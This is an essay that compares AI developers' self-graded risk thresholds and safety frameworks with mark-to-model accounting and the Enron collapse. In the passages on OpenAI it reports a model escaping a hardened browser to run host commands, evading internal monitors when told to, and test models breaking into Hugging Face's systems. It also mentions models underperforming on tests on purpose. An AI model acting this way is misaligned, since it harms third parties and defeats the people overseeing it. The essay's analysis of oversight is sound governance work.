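# Self-assessed risk thresholds in frontier AI and the lessons of mark-to-model accounting

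## How companies value their own assets and grade their own AI models

Companies that build the most capable AI models also judge how dangerous those models are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy listing abilities they consider hazardous, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Each tests its own models for these abilities, decides whether a model has them and chooses the precautions. Outside organisations have begun to check some of this work, but the developer still makes the final decision.

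Companies were valuing their own assets long before AI developers began assessing the risks of their own models. When an asset has no market price, the company's staff calculate its value. The energy trader Enron reported profits from such calculations for years before it went bankrupt in 2001. Banks also estimate their own exposure to losses. The history of these estimates, and of the auditors and regulators who were supposed to check them, is relevant to AI companies and governments now deciding who should judge the risk of an AI model.

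### Mark to market and mark to model

A company has to value what it owns when it prepares its accounts. *Marking to market* means recording an asset at its current market price. If a company buys 1,000 shares at $50 and they close the year at $62, it records them at $62,000. The $12,000 rise counts as profit even though the company hasn't sold any shares. Anyone can check the valuation by looking up the share price.

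Many assets have no such price. Nobody trades one particular 20-year supply contract, or a loan to one particular factory. The company may then *mark to model*, which means recording the asset at a value calculated from a model because no reliable market price exists. The model is often a spreadsheet with uncontroversial arithmetic, and any disagreement is about the numbers that go into it. Some of these inputs come from markets, such as the interest rate on government bonds or the price of gas for delivery next winter. An *unobservable input* is one that the company must estimate because it can't be observed in any market. American accounting rules sort inputs into three levels by how directly they can be observed in markets, and unobservable inputs make up Level 3.

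### A 20-year gas contract

Suppose a company agrees to sell 10 million units of gas a year for 20 years at $3.00 a unit. The contract fixes the volume and the sale price, but not what the company will have to pay for the gas, which is the unobservable input. Traders quote prices for gas delivered over the next few years, but a quote for year 17, if anyone offers one, is hardly a market price. So the staff assume a cost, for example $2.80 a unit every year.

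The margin is then $0.20 a unit, which makes $2 million a year and $40 million over the life of the contract. A dollar due in 20 years is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. The company allows for this by discounting. At a discount rate of 8%, it divides the margin due in one year by 1.08, the margin due in two years by 1.08 twice over, and so on. The first year's $2 million counts as $1.85 million, the tenth year's as $0.93 million and the twentieth year's as only $0.43 million. Added up, with *c* for the assumed cost:

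value = 10 million × (3.00 − *c*) × (1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + … + 1/1.08²⁰) ≈ 98.2 million × (3.00 − *c*)

If the company assumes a gas cost of $2.80, the contract is worth about $19.6 million on the day of signing. At $2.60 it is worth $39.3 million, and at $3.05 it loses $4.9 million. Each cent on the assumed cost moves the value by about $1 million. The discount rate matters less. The contract would be worth $22.9 million at 6% and $17.0 million at 10%, and no rate could turn the profit into a loss, as a higher assumed gas cost can.

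Under mark-to-model accounting, the company records the whole $19.6 million as profit on the day of signing, before it has delivered any gas or received any payment. An accountant who recorded profit as the gas flowed would show nothing that day and $2 million in each of the next 20 years. If $2.80 turns out to be right, both methods reach the same $40 million total, because the marked contract yields the other $20.4 million gradually as the payments draw nearer (about $1.6 million in the first year and $0.15 million in the last). The timing matters a good deal to a manager whose bonus depends on this year's result. Next year's profit will look poor unless the company signs another contract of the same size.

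An estimate of gas costs that is 20 cents more optimistic raises the figure from $19.6 million to $39.3 million. This requires no forged documents, and an analyst might well make the estimate in good faith.

An *external auditor* is an outside party that examines a company's claims and gives an opinion on them. The auditor here can read the contract, redo the arithmetic and question the staff about the $2.80, but has no market price to compare it with either. A *backtest*, a comparison of a model's past predictions with what then happened, would eventually settle the matter, but each year adds only one year of gas costs to test against, and the profit is already in the accounts. Banks can test their models faster. Many set their required capital, the cushion that must absorb their losses, with an *internal model*, which is a bank's own statistical model, used for this purpose with its regulator's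 approval. A model that forecasts daily losses can be checked against about 250 outcomes a year.

### Capability thresholds, safety frameworks and risk reports

The danger of an AI model has no equivalent of a market price. Developers instead use *capability thresholds*, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or restrict a model. A developer sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards in a published policy called a *safety framework*.

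METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, and nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds and to comply with it, but developers still choose where to set the thresholds.

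Testing only partly answers whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company runs automated tests with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold, and it can call in experts for a closer look. OpenAI must then infer from the score what a determined attacker with better tools and months to spare could do, and it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may eventually get out of a model. Its final verdict rests on "holistic judgment". Google DeepMind concedes "some level of subjective analysis" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In a February 2026 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out its threshold for automated research for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The verdict on a model depends on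 the inference from test score to real-world danger, much as the value of the contract depends on the assumed gas cost.

A *risk report* is a developer's written argument about how much risk its current models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report must cover how a model might cause catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, the risk that remains after them, and whether the benefits justify that risk. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A list of limitations follows, and Anthropic also had its own model, Claude,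 review the argument. Conclusions such as "low" and "unlikely" are harder to dispute precisely than a $19.6 million valuation, because a reader can calculate the difference between that figure and another estimate.

### Three thresholds and the people who apply them

Anthropic has lately had more reason to discuss its threshold for automated research than any of its others. The worry is that AI that speeds up AI research would make every other danger arrive sooner. Under the version of its policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic treats the threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires two conditions to hold. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities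 improving at both twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a large share of the doubling. If an ordinary year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at twice the pace multiplies it by 81. However, aggregate capability has no agreed unit, and nobody can observe how fast research would have moved without AI.

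Anthropic's specialists draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do next. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. The company needs approval from both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

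Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, full logs of critical development work, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside party. The first version of the policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, as the research centre GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company now commits to delay only in particular circumstances, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In other circumstances, a pause is optional.

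*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic had recorded a forecast before the event, as happened with the gas contract, but this forecast was unwelcome news. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures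 could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's listed plan for the research threshold does not include such a pause.

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many "hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

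The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the test results and decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, overseen by a board committee. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

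OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in the model. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploit-writing, and in trials led by experts it had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host machine. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient, citing among other evidence that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, against 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

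In that time OpenAI had measured the ability, written the safeguards and judged them good enough. Under the framework, its staff also choose the pass mark for each safeguard. The company was open about some of the remaining problems, reporting in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try. Reasonable people could disagree about whether such a model has "sufficiently" safe controls, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision.

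OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It is unclear how the company now organises the work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

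Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The one most similar to Anthropic's covers a model that people have used to speed up AI research, with the result that the field's progress is "substantially accelerating" compared with the past. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially". Early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level. Staff then assess how close the model is and draw up a response. If they find it still far from the level and the risk acceptable, the response may simply be to move the alert point.

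A model that reaches the level needs a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security against theft of the model, though it may judge its existing security adequate. The company must not release the model, or put it to risky use internally, until "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify that function, and its section on governance is a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that the section is thin and that the company still relies on its own judgment with little accountability to anyone else.

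The companies set different thresholds for this hazard. Anthropic's test for acceleration is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind gives no number. The same acceleration could put one company over its threshold and leave another well below its own.

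### The two practices side by side

Outsiders can see some of this work, on terms the developer agrees to. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a model past its research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the overall judgment. The August report received a partial review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) begins with a notice about a *redaction right*, which is a company's contractual right to remove material from an outside review before publication. Anthropic held that right over any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used it and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI instead announced places for *embedded evaluators* from Apollo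 Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

| | Asset marked to model | AI model and its capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | What the asset is worth today | How dangerous the model's abilities are, and how much risk remains after safeguards |
| Who estimates it | The company's own staff | The developer's own staff; its executives or an internal body decide |
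| What the estimate triggers | Profit or loss in the accounts, and often bonuses | Extra safeguards, outside review, delay, or a halt to development |
| Who gains from a low or high figure | Managers and current shareholders usually gain from a high one | The developer usually gains from a low one, which saves money and time |
| Who can check it | An external auditor now; actual costs and payments later | Reviewers whom the developer admits, often subject to a redaction right; actual incidents later, if any occur |

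The incentives in the fourth row usually push the gas company's staff towards $2.60 and a developer's staff towards "not yet", but they can also push the other way. A company in a bad year may prefer to take all its losses at once so that the next year looks better, and a high danger rating advertises a powerful model. Not everyone accepts the comparison, mainly because a gas contract ends in actual costs that show whether the estimate was right, while an estimate of catastrophic risk may never be tested that way.

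## Enron's modelled profits and the auditor that approved them

Enron recorded profits on long-term contracts years before it could check its estimates against actual payments. The company began as an owner of gas pipelines. By 1991 it also had a new trading subsidiary run by Jeffrey Skilling, Enron Gas Services, which sold natural gas at prices agreed years in advance. Enron wanted to record the whole profit on each sale when it signed the contract, rather than as it delivered the gas.

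### The request to the SEC

On June 11, 1991, Enron told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American public companies, that it planned to mark the subsidiary's gas trades to market. Senate staff later reconstructed the correspondence in *Financial Oversight of Enron*, a report for the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee released in October 2002. Enron argued that the subsidiary was essentially a commodity trader, and that such traders commonly valued their contracts this way, though pipeline companies rarely did. It enclosed a letter from its auditor, Arthur Andersen, calling the method preferable, and another from the accounting firm Ernst & Young confirming that it complied with accepted principles. Enron wanted a letter stating that the SEC's staff did not object.

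The staff took more than seven months to agree. They exchanged at least eight letters with Enron and met twice with its representatives, including Skilling. At one point they suggested that Enron publish the marked results alongside its traditional accounts until it knew better how reliable the measurements were. Enron resisted, replying that it would calculate earnings from "known spreads and balanced positions" and that the figures would not be "significantly dependent on subjective elements".

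A gas trader has a balanced position when it has agreed to buy about as much gas as it has agreed to sell. If the company in the earlier 20-year example had already fixed its purchase cost at $2.80, calculating its 20-cent margin would require little judgment, and recording the value at signing would be much easier to defend. Enron was describing roughly this kind of business.

On January 30, 1992, the SEC's chief accountant, Walter Schuetze, wrote that the staff would not object to Enron using mark-to-market accounting from the first quarter of that year. His letter relied on Enron's promises to use market prices where they existed, and otherwise a model based on objective data such as actual bids and offers. SEC staff told Senate investigators that the savings and loan crisis had influenced them. In the 1980s, many American savings banks had kept failing investments on their books at the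 original cost, which hid the losses from the public, and marking to market looked like a remedy.

Twelve days later Enron answered that it would start a year earlier than agreed, with its 1991 accounts, and that the effect on that year's earnings was not material. But former employees told a trade newspaper in 2002 that two large contracts signed in late 1991 had raised profits significantly. The SEC apparently never replied to Enron, and it had no procedure for checking whether the company kept its promises about objective data. Its staff reviewed the annual report for 1996 in three days and had no comments. They finished reviewing the 1997 report in February 1999, and their three-year cycle put the next review in 2002, after the bankruptcy. In practice the SEC left it to Andersen, which had recommended the method, to check the models.

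### From gas to retail energy, power plants and broadband

An outsider could compare Enron's valuation of a two- or three-year gas contract with market quotes. After the bankruptcy, two senior SEC officials, Herdman and Martin (2001), told Congress in *Correspondence from Chairman W.J. "Billy" Tauzin and Chairman James C. Greenwood* that traders could generally observe prices for delivery up to three years ahead, and that dealers would often quote a fourth or fifth year. Beyond that, a company had to estimate. Accounting rules by then required companies to mark to market any energy contract they held for trading, but gave no specific method, so a wide range of values could result.

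Enron also used the method in businesses with even less market evidence. Its retail arm, Enron Energy Services, sold complicated long-term energy contracts to large commercial customers. To value a contract, it had to make assumptions about energy prices, interest rates and how quickly governments would deregulate energy markets. Former employees told reporters that staff routinely assumed low commodity prices in a contract's later years, used quotes from thinly traded markets that Enron dominated, and projected energy savings that nobody could justify. In the wholesale business, a former manager alleged that staff raised the future prices they assumed, often at the end of a quarter, to produce income.

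These accusations come from former employees, but the later record is consistent with them. By the spring of 2001 the retail arm would apparently have had to report significant losses. Enron merged the retail arm's risk operations with those of the much larger wholesale business, whose results obscured the losses. After the bankruptcy, Enron got court permission to abandon 700 of the retail contracts on the grounds that they were a burden.

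Power plants tied up capital for years and added debt, but selling them gave Enron another way to record profit early. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron sold plants, or stakes in them, and recorded the income as earnings, which its executives called "monetizing" the assets. It also revalued a "merchant" portfolio of investments as their estimated worth changed. In October 2000 managers told directors that energy and communications investments typically produced little cash or profit for one to three years. Willing buyers were scarce. By then, affiliated companies that Enron left out of its own accounts held about $27 billion of its $60 billion in assets.

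Enron's revenue rose from $13.3 billion in 1996 to $100.8 billion in 2000, according to the SEC Historical Society, even though many of its newer ventures failed and cost billions. Its profit was much smaller, and much of it was an estimate. More than half of the $1.41 billion in pre-tax profit that Enron first reported for 2000 came from unrealised trading gains, which were profits it expected to earn in future years. In September 2000, Jonathan Weil reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Enron would have lost money in the second quarter without such gains. In its annual report, Enron said only that the values reflected "management's best estimate" in light of market quotations and a few other factors.

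### Earnings targets and the hunt for new deals

A writer at *Forbes* had warned in 1993 that because Enron was bringing income forward, it would have to sign more and more deals just to report the same or rising income. We can work out how many more from the 20-year gas contract described earlier, which was worth $19.6 million on signing. Suppose a company signs one such contract on the last day of its first year and new ones on the last day of each later year. It wants reported profit to grow by 15% a year, and all its assumptions prove correct.

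| Year | Profit to report ($m) | Profit from older contracts ($m) | Profit needed from new contracts ($m) | Cash margin received ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | 0 | 19.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 26.0 | 3.2 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 29.9 | 5.0 | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 6.8 | 27.5 | 9.0 |

In the fifth year the company reports a profit of $34.3 million and receives $9 million. It must sign 40% more business than in the first year, and if it signs nothing, its profit falls by four-fifths. A manager with a profit target to meet would have to approve a five-cent rise in the assumed cost of gas, which would cut the value of the contracts signed in the first four years by about $21 million and offset most of the gain from the fifth year's deals.

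At Enron such managers had personal reasons to resist. Employees in the retail arm earned bonuses on the full marked value of the deals they completed, so they could collect them long before anyone knew whether a deal would make money. Skilling and other executives received most of their pay in stock options, The Washington Times (2003) reported, and the share price climbed to $90 because of reported profits. In a passage from their risk-management manual, reproduced in Crooked Timber's *Enron, Derivatives, Sorry Excuses for Human Beings*, Enron's managers wrote that management's performance is "generally measured by accounting income, not underlying economics", and that they therefore directed their risk strategies at the accounts.

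Enron's need for credit also gave managers a reason to smooth profits as well as raise them. The company relied on large credit lines to settle its trades every day, and it could borrow cheaply only with a good credit rating, which large swings in earnings put at risk.

### The Blockbuster deal

Broadband was the newest of these businesses. In January 2000 Enron presented its telecommunications network to stock analysts, and its shares rose from $54 to $67 that day. The network had produced no significant recurring revenue. Most of what follows was alleged in the SEC's 2003 *Complaint* against two finance executives of the broadband subsidiary.

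On April 5, 2000, the subsidiary agreed with Blockbuster, the largest American video-rental chain, to deliver films to homes over its own network. Enron did not yet have the technology, and Blockbuster lacked the rights to distribute new films digitally, which it warned could take years to obtain. The partners planned to begin a test in mid-December.

By late summer the subsidiary expected to miss its earnings target for the year. One of the two executives asked a finance expert whether the Blockbuster agreement could yield earnings in the fourth quarter, before a single customer had watched a film. The resulting plan, code-named Braveheart, had four steps:

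1. Staff estimated the revenue that the video service would earn over the life of the contract.
2. Enron formed a joint venture with a small technology supplier, nCube, and an investment vehicle from within its own group, and transferred the contract to the venture.
3. It sold part of its interest in the venture, at a price based on the estimated revenue, to an investment trust funded by the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC).
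4. It recorded the proceeds as earnings: $53 million for the last three months of 2000, then $58 million for the next three.

These sums totalled $111 million and allowed the subsidiary to meet its targets. The venture had no actual revenue, according to an affidavit summarised in the Herald-Standard's *US files charges against Enron execs over broadband venture*.

A real sale would have given the estimate some support, because a bank risking its own money has reason to question an optimistic forecast. The SEC alleged that nobody outside Enron had money at risk. Accounting rules let Enron treat the payment as a sale only if the trust had at least 3% outside equity at risk of loss, and Enron had orally assured CIBC that it would lose nothing. One banker wrote to colleagues that there could be "no documented means of guaranteeing the equity" without spoiling the accounting treatment. Enron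 had also promised nCube its money back within months, with a fixed profit of $100,000 to $200,000. The bank's payment was therefore closer to a loan, and the sale price was Enron's own forecast.

The contract was close to collapse. Enron had missed a December deadline to sign up four regional telephone companies, which gave Blockbuster the right to cancel. Enron negotiated an extension to March 2001, largely to protect the transaction. The day before the transaction closed, a lawyer involved noted that he still expected the contract to end within about two months. At the subsidiary's Christmas party, the deal team put on a skit joking that the set-top boxes had caught fire in tests and that the venture would last one quarter. Enron and Blockbuster announced the end of the agreement on March 9, 2001.

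A jury acquitted one of the two executives in 2006. The other eventually pleaded guilty to a single count of falsifying records.

According to the SEC, the pair had hidden the side promises from Andersen because they believed the auditors would otherwise refuse to approve the deal. If so, the pair deceived the auditors about who carried the risk. The weakness of the revenue forecast was easier to see, because the service had no customers or film rights, and so no results to base a forecast on.

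### What Andersen knew and what it approved

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron, so it was partly examining its own work, and it helped design some of the transactions it later approved. When the SEC proposed tighter limits on auditors' consulting in 2000, an Andersen partner and one of the firm's lobbyists enlisted Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, to write to the SEC opposing them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many non-audit services to the companies they audit.

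Andersen's partners placed Enron in the "Maximum" risk category in their internal assessments for 1999 and 2000, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained. Five partners, including David Duncan, who led the Enron team, signed the 2000 assessment, which rated the pressure on Enron's management "Very Significant". The partners also noted that Enron had "aggressive earnings targets" and used numerous complex transactions to meet them.

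Andersen's auditors passed on some of this to the board. On February 7, 1999, at a meeting in London, they gave the directors on Enron's audit committee a one-page list of accounting issues, each marked with at least one "H" for high risk. Duncan wrote by hand on his own copy, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". A colleague confirmed through his lawyer that the team had discussed this with the committee. Nobody on the committee asked for a second opinion, and Andersen did not recommend any change. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor, later testified that he did not remember the warning. He said that when directors asked the auditors how they felt about the transactions, "the usual expression was one of comfort".

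On February 5, 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. An email sent the next day records a "significant discussion" of the mark-to-market earnings and "the fact that it was 'intelligent gambling'". The partners also discussed Enron's dependence on closing deals to meet its financial goals, and the conflicts of interest of Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, who also ran investment partnerships that traded with the company. They decided to keep Enron, reasoning that they had the right people and processes to manage the risk.

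Carl Bass belonged to Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised on difficult accounting questions, and he had objected to several of Enron's transactions with Fastow's partnerships. In March 2001, Andersen took him off Enron matters at Enron's request, which meant that a client could now change the firm's own technical check on the team auditing it.

Andersen's defence was that Enron had misled it. In February 2002, a special committee of Enron's board, chaired by William Powers, found that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities". In the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen spokesman called the findings self-serving, noted that Enron's directors had picked the committee, and said that Enron had withheld vital information about one partnership. The Blockbuster complaint supports at least part of that defence.

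*Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003), written for the bankruptcy court, found enough evidence for a court to conclude that Andersen had been negligent and had helped Enron's officers breach their duties. Batson added that the decision was not his, and that Andersen could argue that Enron's own wrongdoing should reduce or bar the company's claims. No court ruled on the models. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had stopped auditing public companies.

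Andersen's partners approved the marked contracts knowing that the profits depended on uncertain forecasts, and they called those profits "intelligent gambling". They could have insisted on lower figures or resigned, but they had no market price to prove Enron wrong, and they stood to lose $52 million a year.

### The collapse, and how scholars divide the blame

Enron collapsed in less than three months. On October 16, 2001, it announced $1.01 billion in after-tax charges and disclosed separately that it was cutting shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. On November 8, it announced that it would restate several years of accounts. A rescue merger with its rival Dynegy failed, credit rating agencies cut its rating below investment grade, and it filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

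Most of the announcements that autumn concerned the partnerships, which did a different kind of harm from modelled values. An AI developer that assesses its own models has to make uncertain estimates but need not be hiding anything, whereas Enron's partnerships and similar entities hid its debts and losses. Bringing these into the accounts wiped out about $500 million of past net income. Sham hedges, which were supposed to insure Enron's investments against loss, led to a $710 million pre-tax charge. An error in recording notes received for its own shares overstated equity by $1 billion. Investigators estimated that Enron had disguised a further $7–8 billion of loans as commodity trades. An accountant who had all the contracts and knew of all the side promises could have shown that these entries were wrong without forecasting the price of gas.

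The damage from modelled values is harder to total, but it includes the 700 abandoned retail contracts. In 2001 directors learned that Enron's books overvalued its international assets by $2.3 billion. In April 2002 the bankrupt company announced that it might have to write down its assets by as much as $24 billion. That figure is weak evidence of earlier overvaluation, because bankruptcy itself destroys much of the value of a trading business.

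Enron had recorded gains on its merchant investments, so when their value fell, honest accounting would have meant recording losses. To avoid this, Enron set up entities called the Raptors, which promised to cover the losses, and it recorded about $500 million of revenue from that promise in 2000. The Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, so the protection was worthless if Enron got into trouble. If Enron had kept the investments at cost, it would have had smaller early gains to protect.

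In *Fair-value accounting* (2006), the accounting scholar George Benston follows Enron's activities in order and concludes that its use of fair values, which can be market or modelled prices, was substantially responsible for its demise. He mainly blames the modelled values. By his account, Enron first used estimated values for energy contracts, then extended them to other investments and paid its managers according to the results. He argues that many of its later devices served to hide values that had proved too high.

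*TRACKS*, a review of Enron's accounting, rejects the criticism of marking to model that followed the collapse, and points out that Enron also misused traditional cost accounting. This defence has some merit, since marking to market became common among energy traders and the method alone cannot explain why Enron's accounts went so badly wrong. *Fair value in financial reporting* (2008), a case study of Enron, nevertheless treats the valuation problems as generic and likely to recur as more companies adopt the method. According to *Enron, fair value accounting, and financial crises* (2018), scholars have debated fair value's role in Enron's collapse much less than its role in the 2008 banking crisis.

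The official inquiries may have contributed to that neglect. The court directed Batson mainly to the off-balance-sheet entities, and he generally expressed no view on matters outside that brief. The Powers committee investigated dealings with Fastow's partnerships. Nobody had asked the investigators to revalue the energy contracts, so readers of either report could easily conclude that the partnerships were Enron's only problem.

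Benston's order of events seems the most convincing part of his case. The optimistic valuations came first, and they created losses that somebody later had a motive to hide. But the partnerships explain the sudden loss of confidence in the autumn of 2001 better than the valuations do, and much of the borrowing they concealed would have been dangerous under any valuation method.

Critics of the accounting have proposed different remedies. Charles Lee, an accounting professor interviewed in *Charles Lee* (Andrews, 2014), wants accountants to record the history of a company's assets and leave others to forecast prices. Several experts consulted by the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's staff had no general objection to marking contracts, but preferred to keep gains on contracts without an objective price in a separate account on the balance sheet. Under this approach, shareholders would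 still have seen Enron's estimates, but the company could not have used them to meet a quarterly profit target.

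## The case for letting AI developers judge their own models

Unlike Enron, which assured the SEC that its valuations would hardly depend on judgment, AI developers openly admit that their risk assessments do. They still want to make those assessments themselves. They argue, roughly, that somebody has to exercise judgment and that the people who built the model are in the best position to do so for now. This argument is spread across company policies, announcements and the papers of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

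### What developers know, and when

A developer can test a model while it is still in training. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, staff can first measure how well a partly trained model predicts scientific text, an early sign of ability in that field. Later they can compare its scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, they can ask experts which skill an amateur weapon-maker would lack, such as laboratory technique, and test the model for it. The most demanding method is to have novices rehearse a harmless version of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed.

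Interpreting the results also takes inside knowledge. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to answer, or that it underperformed on purpose. A high score may mean that the test questions were in its training data, which usually only the developer can check.

OpenAI's first warning about Astra shows that a developer can learn about its model's risks well before anyone else. Based on test results from the previous few days, OpenAI concluded one night that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it published the news the next day. It had not yet brought in the government agencies and safety organisations it wanted to test the model.

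Still, a company with full access may not monitor everything. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

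Banks similarly argued that their knowledge justified using internal models. Such knowledge is a good reason to let developers run the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide what the results mean. Enron's staff knew their contracts better than Andersen did, but that didn't make their forecasts neutral. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends some separation between the people who assess a model and those who develop it.

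### A young science

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, was fairly specific. It required tests every three months and a safety margin, so that staff would have warning before a model acquired a dangerous ability. It also set a threshold for models that could copy and sustain themselves without human help.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped or loosened the three-month testing schedule, the safety margin and the self-copying threshold in its 2023 policy. The schedule had pushed staff to test often when they should have been improving the tests, and nobody could predict the safety margin with confidence. The company had also decided that self-copying, at the level it first specified, didn't call for stronger safeguards. If a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into law, developers might have been stuck with requirements that Anthropic changed after 13 months.

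Biological risk has since become harder for Anthropic to judge. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But it can't show that the risk is high either, because a model that passes may still be of little use to someone in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

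This is a good reason to keep particular tests and pass marks out of legislation, but it doesn't settle who should make the remaining judgments. Uncertain evidence gives someone with a stake in the answer more room to reach the one they prefer. In the gas contract, the company had to estimate the price for year 17 because none existed, which is also why its shareholders needed protection from the estimate.

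### Leaks and deadlines

Anthropic lists trade secrets, legal duties, privacy and public safety among its reasons for withholding parts of a risk report. A detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help somebody make one. Until July 2026, the company gave the fully unredacted report to everyone on its staff with regular clearance. It then restricted access, promising the report to at least 200 employees.

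The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be worse, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic cites a report from the research institute RAND that found security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Each outside tester who holds sensitive material gives attackers another target.

But a reviewer can read a risk report without having access to the model's weights. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside reviewers who see nearly everything and must keep it confidential. If the company can trust 200 employees with the full text, it can presumably trust a few carefully chosen reviewers. The danger of leaks is a reason to limit the number of reviewers and require strict security from them.

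Outside review can also be too slow. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, with deeper checks from time to time. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of getting a report. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, so a reviewer on Anthropic's schedule could still have been writing. But OpenAI could have chosen a later release date.

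### Criticism as a check

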